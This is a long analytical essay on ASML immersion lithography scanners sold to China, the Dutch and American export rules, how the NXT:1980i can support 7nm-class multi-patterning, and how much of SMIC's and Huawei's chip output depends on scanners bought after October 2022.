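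The backlog explains 2024 less well. The committee reports that orders for the NXT:1980i, not only deliveries, nearly tripled that year. If it is using "orders" strictly, Chinese fabs placed most of them after the Dutch and American rules of 2023.

The reason Chinese fabs bought the scanners matters for judging ASML and its customers. A fab that ordered a scanner in 2021 was not reacting to a rule from October 2022, and ASML was fulfilling a contract when it delivered the machine. The reason matters less for whether a stricter policy would have kept the machines out of China, because a licence requirement applies when the exporter ships the machine. The Dutch government could therefore have stopped an old order as easily as a new one.

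### Which Chinese companies bought them

Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, played down the importance of the Chinese sales in January 2024. "Ninety percent of our business in China has to do with mature technology," he told Bloomberg in an interview that AJOT carried. This may well be accurate, but "mature technology" could describe either the chips that ASML's customers say they make or the machines themselves. If Wennink counted the NXT:1980i as mature, the 90 per cent would include a scanner that the United States had just restricted because advanced fabs can use it.

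The House Select Committee on the CCP found that in 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion worth of equipment to Chinese entities that were on an American restriction list at the time of the sale. That was about a quarter of the nearly $12 billion ASML earned from China that year. Tokyo Electron, the Japanese toolmaker, sold $1.23 billion worth to such entities, and the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million worth.

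These sales were generally legal, and the committee says it does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law. It counted companies on any of three American lists: one that restricts exports, one that restricts investment, and one that names companies the Defense Department links to China's military.

The $2.98 billion also leaves out nearly all 2024 sales to SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, because the United States put them on its export list only in December of that year. These chipmakers, which the committee links to Huawei, were among the customers that worried it most, and all three were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of every toolmaker it investigated. Counting sales to every company on a list by February 2025 roughly doubles the combined total for ASML and Tokyo Electron, from 9 to 19 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

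Wennink's figure of 90 per cent and the committee's figure of a quarter can both be true. A company on an American list can run plants that make older chips, and SMIC, on the list since 2020, runs many. Wennink also spoke before most of the 2024 sales took place. But the committee's figure does show that ASML's large Chinese business included sales to companies that Washington did not regard as harmless.

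Neither number separates out the immersion scanners that went to advanced logic fabs. At the American Enterprise Institute's prices, $2.98 billion would have bought the listed companies between 38 and 53 immersion scanners. They also bought other equipment, so the true number was lower. At least 40 per cent of the roughly 90 immersion scanners that year therefore went to buyers that were not on any American list at the time, some of them with ties to Huawei.

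Many buyers do not make logic chips. Yangtze Memory (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory for storage, was also among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. So was a sister company of Changxin Memory (CXMT), China's leading maker of the working memory that computers and AI chips need. Memory makers use immersion scanners to print their own fine patterns. Other machines went to fabs that make older logic chips, at least according to the buyers.

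The roughly 250 scanners from 2022 to 2025 therefore can't all be counted as capacity for Huawei's processors. But a machine's stated use can change. The committee warns that an unlisted company can pass a scanner to another fab or use it for more advanced chips than regulators expected. Demand may also be shifting towards logic chips. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July that the additional Chinese demand this year comes mainly from domestic makers of logic chips (Ning 2026, *ASML预计2026年中国市场净销售额占比约20%*), though that category includes older chips as well as advanced ones.

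## What the NXT:1980i can make

Nearly all the immersion scanners that China bought in 2024 were NXT:1980i machines, so the third premise, that China's scanners can make advanced chips, depends mainly on this model. The Dutch order of 2023 required a licence for scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, the product page for one version of the machine, gives an overlay of 1.6 nm or less when the same scanner prints both patterns, so the order exempted the machine by a tenth of a nanometre.

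When it shipped the first NXT:1980Di, ASML (2015) announced that the machine had achieved an overlay of 1.2 nm in company tests, which is below that limit. But the order uses a scanner's maximum overlay, so a single result below the limit does not make a model subject to licensing.

### Why regulators measured overlay

ASML's current immersion scanners, the NXT:1980i, NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i, all have a numerical aperture of 1.35 and a resolution of 38 nm, so a rule based on either figure covers all of them or none. Graphien points out that with k1 at 0.25, the resolution formula covers even the 1700i, which ASML had not built for more than a decade.

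Overlay, by contrast, improved from model to model. Raaijmakers (2021), reporting on a conference talk by ASML's Bart Paarhuis, gives 3 nm for the NXT:1950i, 1.4 nm for the NXT:2000i and 1 nm for the NXT:2050i. Multi-patterning depends more on overlay than on any other aspect of the scanner's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) justifies the American limit on the grounds that the restricted scanners reduce "edge placement error", the inaccuracy between patterns in the same layer.

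Both governments use the same measure, dedicated chuck overlay. The chuck is the table that holds the wafer. In ASML's test, the scanner prints a grid of 49 marks, prints another on the next layer, and measures how far apart the two grids are. The result applies to one scanner working alone, whereas the NXT:1980Di's overlay across a matched set of scanners is up to 2.5 nm.

This difference may explain where the two limits were set. According to Graphien, matched sets with an overlay of about 2.5 nm failed at 7nm multi-patterning. If other models lose as much accuracy in a matched set as the NXT:1980Di does, a scanner at the Dutch limit of 1.50 nm on its own would have an overlay of about 2.3 nm in a set, which is just good enough. The Dutch limit would then cover the scanners that a fab can use for 7nm chips in the ordinary way, as part of a matched set. The American limit of 2.40 nm would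 also cover scanners, such as the NXT:1980i, that are good enough only when the fab keeps each wafer on one machine.

The Dutch government adopted the American limit in September 2024. In the notes to its amended order, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), it acknowledged that scanners between 1.50 and 2.40 nm can also be relevant to making advanced chips with military uses.

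### How a fab gets 7nm chips out of it

A fab can cut the NXT:1980Di's alignment error from 2.5 to 1.6 nm by sending a wafer back to the same scanner for every exposure of a layer. In the earlier example, with 20 nm gaps between lines, the narrowest gap would then be 18.4 nm instead of 17.5 nm. Relying on one scanner carries a limited risk of delay, because only a handful of layers at 7nm need this and breakdowns are rare. ASML puts uptime above 97 per cent, and Graphien writes that its engineers start work on a badly broken machine within hours.

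Processing distorts a wafer slightly, so before each exposure the scanner locates alignment marks on the wafer and corrects for its shape. Measuring more marks reduces the error further but takes more time. Raaijmakers reports that the NXT:2000i could measure 28 marks at 275 wafers an hour. At the NXT:2050i's 295 wafers an hour, there was time for only 20 until ASML's engineers found ways to measure faster. Paarhuis told the conference that "increasing throughput is quite easy" but that overlay and focus get worse.

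A fab can also run a scanner more slowly to measure more marks. A scanner spends 13.1 seconds on each wafer at 275 wafers an hour and 12.2 seconds at 295, so measuring eight fewer marks saved about 0.9 seconds. If the NXT:1980i measures at a similar rate, cutting its throughput by a fifth would leave time for about 30 more marks on every wafer. Gentler movements should also reduce the errors caused by vibration.

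The fab can also correct mistakes before they become permanent, because an exposure at first changes only the light-sensitive coating. A separate tool measures the overlay, and if the error is too large, the fab strips the coating, applies a new one and exposes the wafer again, correcting for the measured error. Graphien says this always gives the best possible result, but a fab that repeats 30 per cent of its exposures needs 30 per cent more scanners.

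None of this requires a newer scanner, only more of the old ones and more measuring tools.

### Why leading fabs avoid the trade

TSMC and Samsung can buy EUV machines, which print a critical 7nm layer in one pass. ASML rates the NXE:3400C, an EUV scanner from 2019, at 135 to 170 wafers an hour, depending on how much light the coating needs. One pass therefore takes 21 to 27 seconds per wafer. At 275 wafers an hour, an immersion scanner takes 26 seconds for two passes, 39 for three and 52 for four. It is roughly as fast as EUV on layers that need two passes, but takes about one and a half to two and a half times as long on layers that need three or four.

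The lower price of immersion scanners offsets much of this. A layer with three passes needs 1.5 to 1.9 immersion scanners for every EUV scanner. At the American Enterprise Institute's prices, those immersion scanners would cost about $80 million to $145 million, while an EUV scanner costs at least $150 million.

The larger costs of extra exposures arise outside the scanner. Each exposure needs its own mask, coating and measurement, and usually another round of etching and cleaning, and any of these steps can ruin chips. Samsung said that EUV would cut mask steps at 7nm by at least a quarter, according to MacSurfer's *Samsung unveils 7nm technology with EUV*. A foundry that competes on price and delivery time therefore has good reason to use EUV.

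Chinese fabs cannot buy EUV machines, so they can make 7nm chips only by multi-patterning. Huawei cannot take its orders to TSMC and has to accept what SMIC can deliver. The state also bears part of the cost. The House Select Committee on the CCP puts the three rounds of China's main chip investment fund at about $100 billion. SemiAnalysis calculated that doubling the cost of lithography would raise the cost of a 14nm-class wafer by only about 19 per cent. The increase would be different at 7nm, where lithography takes more steps, but subsidies can cover this kind of cost.

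### The NXT:1980i and its successors

On paper, the NXT:1980Di differs from the first model under Dutch licensing by 0.2 nm of overlay:

| | NXT:1980Di | NXT:2000i | NXT:2050i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 38 nm | 38 nm | 38 nm |
| Overlay, one scanner alone | 1.6 nm | 1.4 nm | 1.0 nm |
| Wafers per hour | 275 | 275 | 295 |
| Dutch licence needed since | September 2024 | September 2023 | September 2023 |

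How a fab uses a scanner can matter more than which model it has. An NXT:1980Di that prints every exposure of a layer itself has an overlay error of 1.6 nm. An NXT:2000i that shares those exposures with other scanners would have an error of about 2.2 nm, if it loses accuracy at the same rate as the older model. If both machines printed every exposure themselves, the NXT:2000i would be ahead, but only by 0.2 nm.

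Some of the newer models' advantage is also useless in China. ASML presented the NXT:2000i as a companion to EUV, with better alignment between layers printed on the two kinds of machine, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML Announces Holistic Lithography Product Suite for The 7/5 Nanometer Node*. Paarhuis said that logic chipmakers wanted the NXT:2050i to match EUV more closely for their 3nm processes. A fab without EUV gains nothing from closer matching with EUV, but it still benefits from better alignment between immersion exposures.

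TSMC's history suggests that the older scanners are good enough for 7nm. Rhodium Group dates both TSMC's first 7nm process and ASML's release of the NXT:2000i to 2018. TSMC must therefore have developed most of the process on older scanners, and it probably made many of the first chips on them too.

Chinese fabs often have nothing better than the NXT:1980i for the finest layers of a chip. In December 2025 the Financial Times, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, reported that many of them rely on older ASML machines, notably the NXT:1980i, for 7nm chips. Other evidence seems to suggest the machine is less capable. Graphien associates the NXT:1980Di with 10nm logic chips, and ASML markets a later version, the NXT:1980Fi, for "mid-critical" layers, the ones just above the most sensitive transistor layers. But these descriptions reflect how fabs use the machine when they have a better one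 for the finest layers.

The same Financial Times report also says that Chinese fabs have upgraded their scanners, which complicates the comparison. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, the new parts include wafer stages, optical elements and sensors. Some of the 7nm chips may therefore come from machines that perform better than they did when ASML delivered them. That makes the chips weaker evidence of what an unmodified NXT:1980i can make, but it also weakens the case for exempting the model, since its overlay can be improved after sale. ASML designed the range for such improvements, and its *DUV lithography systems* advertises packages that can bring any NXT machine up to the latest technology.

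For 7nm-class chips, the exempt machine was therefore a near substitute for those that required a licence. A fab that uses it has a little less room for error, so it needs more scanner time and probably gets a lower yield.

The difference in overlay matters more at 5nm. At TSMC's 5nm spacing of 28 nm, the gaps are about 14 nm wide and direct printing takes at least three immersion exposures. If the scanner aligns the second and third patterns to the first, they can shift in opposite directions, and the error between them can reach twice the overlay. That is 3.2 nm on the NXT:1980Di (23 per cent of the gap), 2.8 nm on the NXT:2000i (20 per cent) and 2.0 nm on the NXT:2050i (14 per cent).

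Self-aligned patterning avoids much of this problem. In the version SemiAnalysis considers, the scanner prints lines 112 nm apart, and depositing films along their edges twice divides that spacing by four. The scanner only has to resolve a half-pitch of 56 nm, a comfortable k1 of 0.39. The NXT:1980i can do this as well as any newer model, since its optics have the same resolution as theirs.

But the films form only continuous lines, which the fab has to cut into separate wires with further exposures. At this spacing, a cut more than 7 nm out of place leaves part of its own line standing or damages the next one. The limit at TSMC's 7nm spacing is 10 nm. Every other error, such as an uneven line or a cut of the wrong size, uses up part of that allowance, so an extra 0.6 nm of error from the scanner matters more here than at TSMC's 7nm spacing.

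ASML's specifications don't show how much this lowers yield. The House Select Committee on the CCP says the NXT:2000i and later models can make 5nm chips, and in some cases 3nm, probably at reduced yields. It describes the NXT:1980i as a 7nm machine that Chinese fabs may be trying to use for more advanced chips, with a significant loss of efficiency. Graphien considered the question of 5nm still open in 2023. Keeping the newer models out of China from 2024 probably made 5nm chips harder to produce, but it did much less to limit 7nm production.

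### What 90 scanners could print

Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute estimate that the 90 or so immersion scanners China bought in 2024 could sustain "several million" 7nm-class wafer starts, presumably per year. They do not show the whole calculation, but it can be reconstructed from their inputs. At 275 wafers an hour, around the clock, 90 scanners make about 217 million passes a year. A 7nm wafer takes 80 or more lithography steps, about a dozen of which need two to four exposures on an immersion scanner. With 80 steps, that comes to 92 to 116 passes per wafer. If immersion scanners made all of these passes, the fleet could handle 1.9 to 2.4 million wafers a year, which is fewer than "several million" would normally mean.

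But fabs print their less demanding layers on dry scanners. The dozen critical layers take 24 to 48 immersion passes. If another 10 to 20 layers need one immersion pass each, the total is about 35 to 70 passes per wafer. This range is an assumption, since fabs do not publish the number. It implies an output of 3.1 to 6.2 million wafers a year, in line with the institute's estimate.

No fab runs its scanners at full speed all year, though. The NXT:2000i has the same nominal speed as the NXT:1980i, 275 wafers an hour or 6,600 a day, but its record was 4,600 in a day, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* page. ASML says its latest immersion machines have exceeded 6,000 a day, but some of those have a higher nominal speed. The NXT:1980Fi runs at up to 330 wafers an hour, or 7,920 a day.

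The table starts from the nominal speed and applies one correction after another. The last three are assumptions about a fab that uses the scanners for multi-patterning:

| Correction | Passes per scanner per day | Passes by 90 scanners per year |
|---|---|---|
| None: 275 wafers an hour without a pause | 6,600 | 217 million |
| Every day equals the NXT:2000i's record | 4,600 | 151 million |
| Ordinary days instead of record days | 4,000 | 131 million |
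| A fifth slower, for better alignment | 3,200 | 105 million |
| One-tenth more exposures, for rework | 2,900 | 96 million |

With 96 million useful passes, the fleet could support 1.4 million wafers a year if each wafer needs 70 passes, or 2.7 million if each needs 35. That is about 115,000 to 230,000 wafer starts a month, which is less than half of what the nominal speed implies but still substantial. Every ten scanners would support 13,000 to 25,000 wafer starts a month.

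SemiAnalysis reached a similar conclusion about older machines in early 2023, before any Dutch licensing of immersion scanners. It counted more than a hundred deep ultraviolet scanners at SMIC alone and estimated that they could support well over 100,000 7nm wafers a month. By the calculation above, that output would take 40 to 80 immersion scanners, plus dry scanners for the other layers. The estimate is generous, because SMIC would have had to stop making most of its older chips to free that many scanners. But even a fraction of them could have equipped a substantial 7nm line without the machines China bought later.

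These figures are upper limits, and Huawei's plans give an idea of how far below them China's output is. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into its AI chips. If each die is as large as the Nvidia chip in Rhodium's example, so that 66 fit on a wafer, and only 20 per cent work, each wafer yields about 13 good dies. Huawei would then need about 121,000 wafers a year, or 10,000 a month, which four to eight scanners could print.

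Huawei could aim far higher if scanners were the only constraint. Its targets are lower partly because many of the 90 machines went to memory makers and producers of older chips, and SMIC also needs immersion scanners for its other products. A fab uses some of its wafers for tests and development, and the rest go to phone processors as well as AI chips.

The other machines in the fab matter at least as much as the scanners. Each additional exposure creates more work for the tools that etch, deposit, clean and measure, and a line can run no faster than its slowest group of tools. SemiAnalysis notes that American companies hold most of the world market for etching, deposition and process control, which includes overlay measurement. The American rules of October 2022 therefore restrict the tools that a fab needs more of when it uses multi-patterning. A fab that cannot get enough of them will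 leave some of its scanners idle.

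## What SMIC and Huawei have produced with immersion tools

SMIC was making 7nm-class chips before any government restricted the sale of immersion scanners to China. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and measures them, identified one in a bitcoin-mining machine. It was made with N+1, SMIC's first 7nm-class process. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown for SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) recall that SemiAnalysis reported around the same time that SMIC had started shipping N+1 chips. The first broad American rule on chipmaking equipment followed in October, and the first Dutch licence requirement for immersion scanners came almost a year later.

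The Dutch order would therefore have come too late to keep SMIC from making any 7nm-class chips, even if it had been issued in October 2022. The United States had an earlier opportunity when it put SMIC on its export list in 2020. But according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the US government attached a permissive licensing policy to the listing and kept approving equipment for the company.

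The mining chip doesn't show that SMIC could produce much. Such chips are small and consist of many copies of one simple circuit, so a foundry can sell them even when its process is immature. The fourth premise, that China's output of advanced chips depends on the scanners it bought after October 2022, therefore has to be tested on the larger chips that came later.

### The Mate 60 Pro processor

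Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro at the end of August 2023 with its own Kirin 9000S processor. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC made the chip on N+2, its second 7nm-class process. Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* describes N+2 as reportedly a close copy of TSMC's N7. The chip was a step back for Huawei, whose previous flagship processor was made on TSMC's 5nm process. After losing access to TSMC in late 2020, Huawei had used Qualcomm processors without 5G in its flagship phones.

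ASML's scanners almost certainly printed the chip, though the evidence is indirect. SMIC had no EUV machines. *Tech War or Phony War?* (Fuller, 2023) found that Chinese toolmakers had no presence in the commercial lithography market, and two years later the House committee wrote that China had still not produced a commercially viable deep ultraviolet machine. The remaining possible suppliers are ASML and Nikon, and ASML ships about 90 per cent of immersion scanners.

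SMIC probably bought most of those scanners before October 2022. A fab typically needs months to install and test a new scanner, and a 7nm-class wafer then spends about three months in production. Packaging the chips and assembling the phones takes more time. A scanner would therefore have had to arrive by about the end of 2022 to help make the first batch. Some may have arrived in time, since roughly 40 immersion scanners reached China between October 2022 and August 2023, but SMIC must already have had most of the line in place.

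Fuller, who studies Chinese technology policy at Copenhagen Business School, calls the processor a direct result of loose American licensing. A source close to American toolmakers told him that the Commerce Department was approving licences with little regard for its own technical standards. He also reports that SMIC's orders for its older fabs included equipment that only its advanced Shanghai fab could plausibly use, and that outside vendors, some probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought spare parts for the Shanghai fab.

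His chronology does not fit the first part of this explanation well. Sales by Applied Materials and Lam Research to China fell for nearly three quarters after October 2022 and surged only in the third quarter of 2023, when the phone was about to go on sale. Those machines could have increased production in 2024, but they arrived too late for the first Kirin 9000S. The spare parts are a better explanation, because they kept an existing line running.

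The Dutch order took effect within days of the phone's release, too late to have affected it. Huawei's phone processors stayed on N+2 for about two years, through the Kirin 9010 and 9020.

### Is N+3 a 7nm or a 5nm process?

The next process, N+3, appeared in November 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* recounts that observers disagreed about whether N+3 was a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2, partly because SMIC had published no roadmap with such names. TechInsights measured the chip and concluded in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that N+3 was a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology and significantly less scaled than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

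Ahmad and Wagner published detailed measurements in June 2026. For comparison, they also cut open a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, an improved 7nm process that uses some EUV. They calculated transistor density from the area of two common circuits, weighting a simple logic gate at 60 per cent and a one-bit storage circuit at 40 per cent.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
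| Height of a row of circuits | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Distance between transistor gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Finest metal pitch | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Transistors per square millimetre | about 93 million | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

N+3 fits about 22 per cent more transistors than N+2 into the same area. This comparison uses a density for N+2 calculated from its row height and gate spacing, assuming that its circuits are otherwise laid out like those of N+3.

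SMIC's N+3 is better described as a 7nm-class process than a 5nm one, although it resembles 5nm on one measure. Its gates are as far apart as those of N6, a version of TSMC's 7nm process, and its transistor density is only 5 per cent higher. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future SMIC process with 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre would match TSMC's 5nm, and N+3's density is 18 per cent below that. N+3's finest wires are 32.5 nm apart, a little closer to the 28 nm of TSMC's 5nm node than to the 40 nm of its 7nm node, but these wires only make short connections within a circuit.

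吕 (2026), in *绝境突围的麒麟芯片* ("The Kirin chip that broke out of a desperate position"), reports that a Huawei paper gives the Kirin 9030 Pro 155 million transistors per square millimetre, 37 per cent more than Ahmad and Wagner measured. Huawei's figure would make N+3 denser than TSMC's 5nm, but Huawei evidently counts differently. He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, writes in the Huawei paper that shrinking circuits beyond what the industry calls 7nm requires EUV, which Huawei cannot get, and this is hard to reconcile with the idea that N+3 is a 5nm process.

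SMIC reached this density by using more multi-patterning than TSMC needs for N6. It evidently made its finest wires with the self-aligned method that divides the printed spacing by four, starting from lines 130 nm apart. The cuts that separate these wires can be out of place by only about 8 nm, compared with 10 nm at the wire spacing of TSMC's 7nm process. The published measurements cannot show which ASML model SMIC used, because the NXT:1980i and its successors have the same resolution.

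The Kirin 9030 is much less efficient than foreign phone chips. Ahmad and Wagner found that one of Apple's current low-power cores does 20 per cent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. The Apple core therefore does more than five times as much work per watt. A core in Apple's M1, a 5nm chip from 2020, is 57 per cent faster than Huawei's at similar power.

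Chip design also affects efficiency, so SMIC's process does not account for all of this gap. The Kirin 9030's smallest cores are 45 per cent more efficient at integer work than the Kirin 9020's, while its middle cores are 7 per cent less efficient. Both kinds of core moved from N+2 to N+3, so the difference between them must come largely from Huawei's design choices.

### Stacking two dies in one phone chip

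In October 2026 Huawei introduced the Kirin 9050 Pro, which gains density by stacking two dies. The Chinese video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut one open. According to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, a die made on the N+3 process does most of the computing and is bonded to a die made on N+2 that holds the cache and connections. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed which processes the chip uses.

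Huawei's reported rise in transistor density, from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre, comes from counting the transistors on two stacked dies against the area of one. Each layer averages 119 million, less than the 155 million Huawei reports for the previous, single-layer chip. The advance came from the design and the bonding, and did not require a finer process from SMIC.

But stacking uses more of SMIC's capacity. Each phone now takes silicon from two wafers, and AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026) notes that the method requires more wafers for the same number of chips. Stacking lets a company without EUV improve performance by using more immersion scanner time, so the number of scanners matters more than it did for the Kirin 9030.

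### How many advanced wafers SMIC can start

SMIC does not publish its 7nm-class capacity, and outside estimates are rough. *华为43%，寒武11%* ("Huawei 43 per cent, Cambricon 11 per cent"), a July 2026 column on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, says SMIC is aiming for 70,000 N+2 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026. The column gives few sources. It puts Huawei's share at 15,000 wafers a month, or 43 per cent, which implies a total of about 35,000, half the target. The share it gives to Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, implies nearly the same total. These shares may describe capacity earlier in the year, but the column doesn't explain the discrepancy.

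The column also equates 70,000 wafers a month with about 2.6 million AI chips a year, which seems far too few. If 66 large dies fit on a wafer and half of them work, 2.6 million chips with two dies each would need about 158,000 wafers, but SMIC would start 840,000 a year at the target rate. Either phone processors and other products would use more than four-fifths of those wafers, or the capacity figure is too high. The best available estimate for late 2026 is therefore 35,000 to 70,000 wafer starts a month, and the lower end seems safer.

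There are other reports that capacity is scarce. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its total capacity, including capacity for older chips, in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them.

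The foundry group Hua Hong may become a second supplier. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the Chinese government told it to. In August 2026, James still described SMIC as China's only 7nm-class foundry, so Hua Hong has probably contributed little so far.

### Yield and cost

The figures most often quoted for SMIC's costs are at best an early estimate. The American Enterprise Institute says that SMIC's 5nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and that its yields are as low as 20 per cent. It takes both numbers from a March 2025 item on the hardware site TechPowerUp. SMIC was reportedly still finishing the process then, and the first N+3 phone did not go on sale for another eight months.

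The yield figure also means little without a chip size, because a process with a 20 per cent yield could be good enough for phones or unusable for AI chips, depending on which chip was measured. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres, so roughly 450 fit on a wafer, compared with 66 large AI chips. A 20 per cent yield for the large AI chip would imply about 105 defects per wafer, and the same process would produce phone processors with a yield of about 79 per cent. A 20 per cent yield for the phone processor would imply more than 700 defects per wafer, and fewer than one large AI chip in 50,000 would be free of them. Chip designers can switch off damaged parts of a chip and sell the rest, but not with that many defects.

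According to 3DTested's article on the teardown, TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy also expected N+3 to have significant yield problems because of its tightly spaced wires, but he gave no number.

钛媒体 puts the yield of the older N+2 process at just over 50 per cent in 2025. It also says that each N+2 wafer costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's. The American Enterprise Institute gives the same range for 5nm, so one estimate has probably been applied to two processes. If it is right for N+2, and if TSMC's yield is 78 per cent, the column's figure for TSMC's 3nm process, a working chip from SMIC costs a little over twice as much as one from TSMC. If SMIC's yield were 20 per cent, it would cost between five and six times as much.

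These costs have not stopped SMIC from expanding. James reports that SMIC's net profit nearly tripled from a year earlier to $479 million in the second quarter of 2026. Its Chinese customers cannot easily go elsewhere, so it can pass at least part of these costs on to them.

### Ascend chips and the dies from TSMC

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip volumes for 2025 differ by a factor of four. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The American Enterprise Institute lists 800,000 as reported shipments, but it cites a Wall Street Journal article from April 2025, so the figure must have been a forecast. 钛媒体 later put the year's actual shipments at 812,000.

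Both estimates could be right, because Kessler estimated what Huawei could make and the others estimated what it shipped. According to the American Enterprise Institute, most of the 2025 chips contained dies from TSMC wafers that Huawei had stockpiled, so Huawei and its suppliers only had to package them. Huawei could have shipped 800,000 chips if SMIC supplied the dies for 200,000 and the stockpile supplied the rest.

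The institute writes that Huawei imported the TSMC wafers before American sanctions took effect. The SemiAnalysis report it cites has "TSMC Continued Production" in its title, which suggests that some came later. In either case, TSMC printed the dies in Taiwan, so they don't show what China can do with Dutch scanners. Most of the 800,000 chips that critics cite as evidence of what the "loophole" made possible use these TSMC dies.

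SMIC needed very little scanner capacity for its part in the 2025 total. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip that year, contains two dies, so SMIC would have needed to make 400,000 good dies for 200,000 chips. At 66 dies per wafer and a yield between 20 and 50 per cent, this takes 1,000 to 2,600 wafer starts a month, which one or two immersion scanners could print.

The target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 AI chips at two dies each, which is about as many as Huawei shipped in 2025. But more of the dies would have to come from SMIC as the stock from TSMC runs out. If Kessler's ceiling was right, SMIC would have to make about four times as many as in 2025. Ascend volumes in 2026 are therefore much better evidence about the scanners than 2025 volumes.

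Huawei's statements this autumn suggest that SMIC has struggled to keep up with demand. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September that limited capacity kept the supply of Ascend 950 chips below domestic demand. Richard Yu, who runs its phone business, told reporters later that month that advanced capacity in China "remains very limited" and that phone and AI chips compete for it. AsiaOne reports no shipment figure from either man, so it is unclear whether Huawei will reach 1.6 million dies.

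Huawei has moved the launch of its next AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The earlier launch shows that the design is ahead of schedule, but Huawei will still need wafers to make the chip in quantity.

### What depends on scanners bought after October 2022

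The table converts each of these volumes into the number of immersion scanners required, using the earlier estimate that ten NXT:1980i machines can support 13,000 to 25,000 7nm-class wafer starts a month. N+3 needs more exposures than N+2, so a line that runs mostly N+3 would need more scanners.

| Output | Wafer starts per month | Immersion scanners needed |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's dies for 200,000 Ascend chips (2025) | 1,000 to 2,600 | 1 to 2 |
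| 1.6 million Ascend dies (2026 target) | 4,000 to 10,000 | 2 to 8 |
| Huawei's reported share of N+2 | 15,000 | 6 to 12 |
| All N+2 capacity, as implied by Huawei's share | 35,000 | 14 to 27 |
| SMIC's reported target for the end of 2026 | 70,000 | 28 to 54 |

Even the largest number in the table is well below the roughly 145 immersion scanners that Chinese fabs bought in 2023 and 2024.

SMIC might have managed much of this with the machines it already had by early 2023. SemiAnalysis counted a hundred or more deep ultraviolet scanners there at the time. If a third of them were immersion models, those could have supported at least 43,000 wafer starts a month. That is enough for the lower estimate of today's N+2 capacity, but SMIC would have had to make fewer other chips. The scanners it bought later may have let it keep making both kinds, and so added as much to China's output of older chips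 as to its output of advanced ones.

3DTested claims that SMIC reached N+3 with equipment it had bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. If so, the delay in Dutch licensing did not help SMIC develop the process. But the article gives no evidence that the equipment was bought before 2022, and the claim fits poorly with the Financial Times report that Chinese fabs have upgraded their ASML scanners with new stages and sensors. SMIC could also have developed N+3 on a few old scanners and then used newer ones to produce it in volume.

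The evidence that the later purchases mattered is strongest for the growth in 2026. If SMIC is doubling its N+2 capacity from 35,000 to 70,000 wafer starts a month, it needs another 14 to 27 immersion scanners. It will probably use machines it bought after October 2022, perhaps including some it had kept in reserve. It is unlikely to take scanners from its older lines, because it has almost no spare capacity and its customers are paying higher prices. Any new line at Hua Hong would probably also use machines bought after October 2022.

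On this evidence, the fourth premise fails for the 2022 chip and probably for the first Mate 60 Pro processors. It also fails for most of the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025. The premise is plausible for the increase in SMIC's output since then, but nobody outside the industry can say how much of that increase depends on the newer scanners, because they don't know how many of the roughly 250 immersion scanners China bought from 2022 to 2025 went to SMIC, which models those were, or which production lines use them. ASML probably knows much of this because it services scanners on site in China, but it has not published a count by fab.

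## Whether the lack of EUV still limits China

The scanners China bought after October 2022 probably let SMIC make more advanced chips than it otherwise could. That matters less if the chips are too weak, too expensive or too few to compete with TSMC's. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considers SMIC stuck at 7nm because of the equipment controls, and Huawei stuck with it. People who think the EUV decision of 2019 settled the matter reason roughly as follows:

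1. Without EUV, each finer process needs more exposures, and every added step can ruin chips.
2. A working chip therefore costs more with each generation.
3. TSMC keeps moving to finer processes, so SMIC falls further behind.
4. China's total output of computing power stays small.
5. The late rules on immersion scanners therefore did not decide the contest.

Fedasiuk and Torres, who want much stricter immersion rules, accept most of this, including that Huawei produces a fraction of what the US-led industry makes. They reject only the conclusion. Their position is consistent, because Huawei's output might have been even smaller without the immersion scanners.

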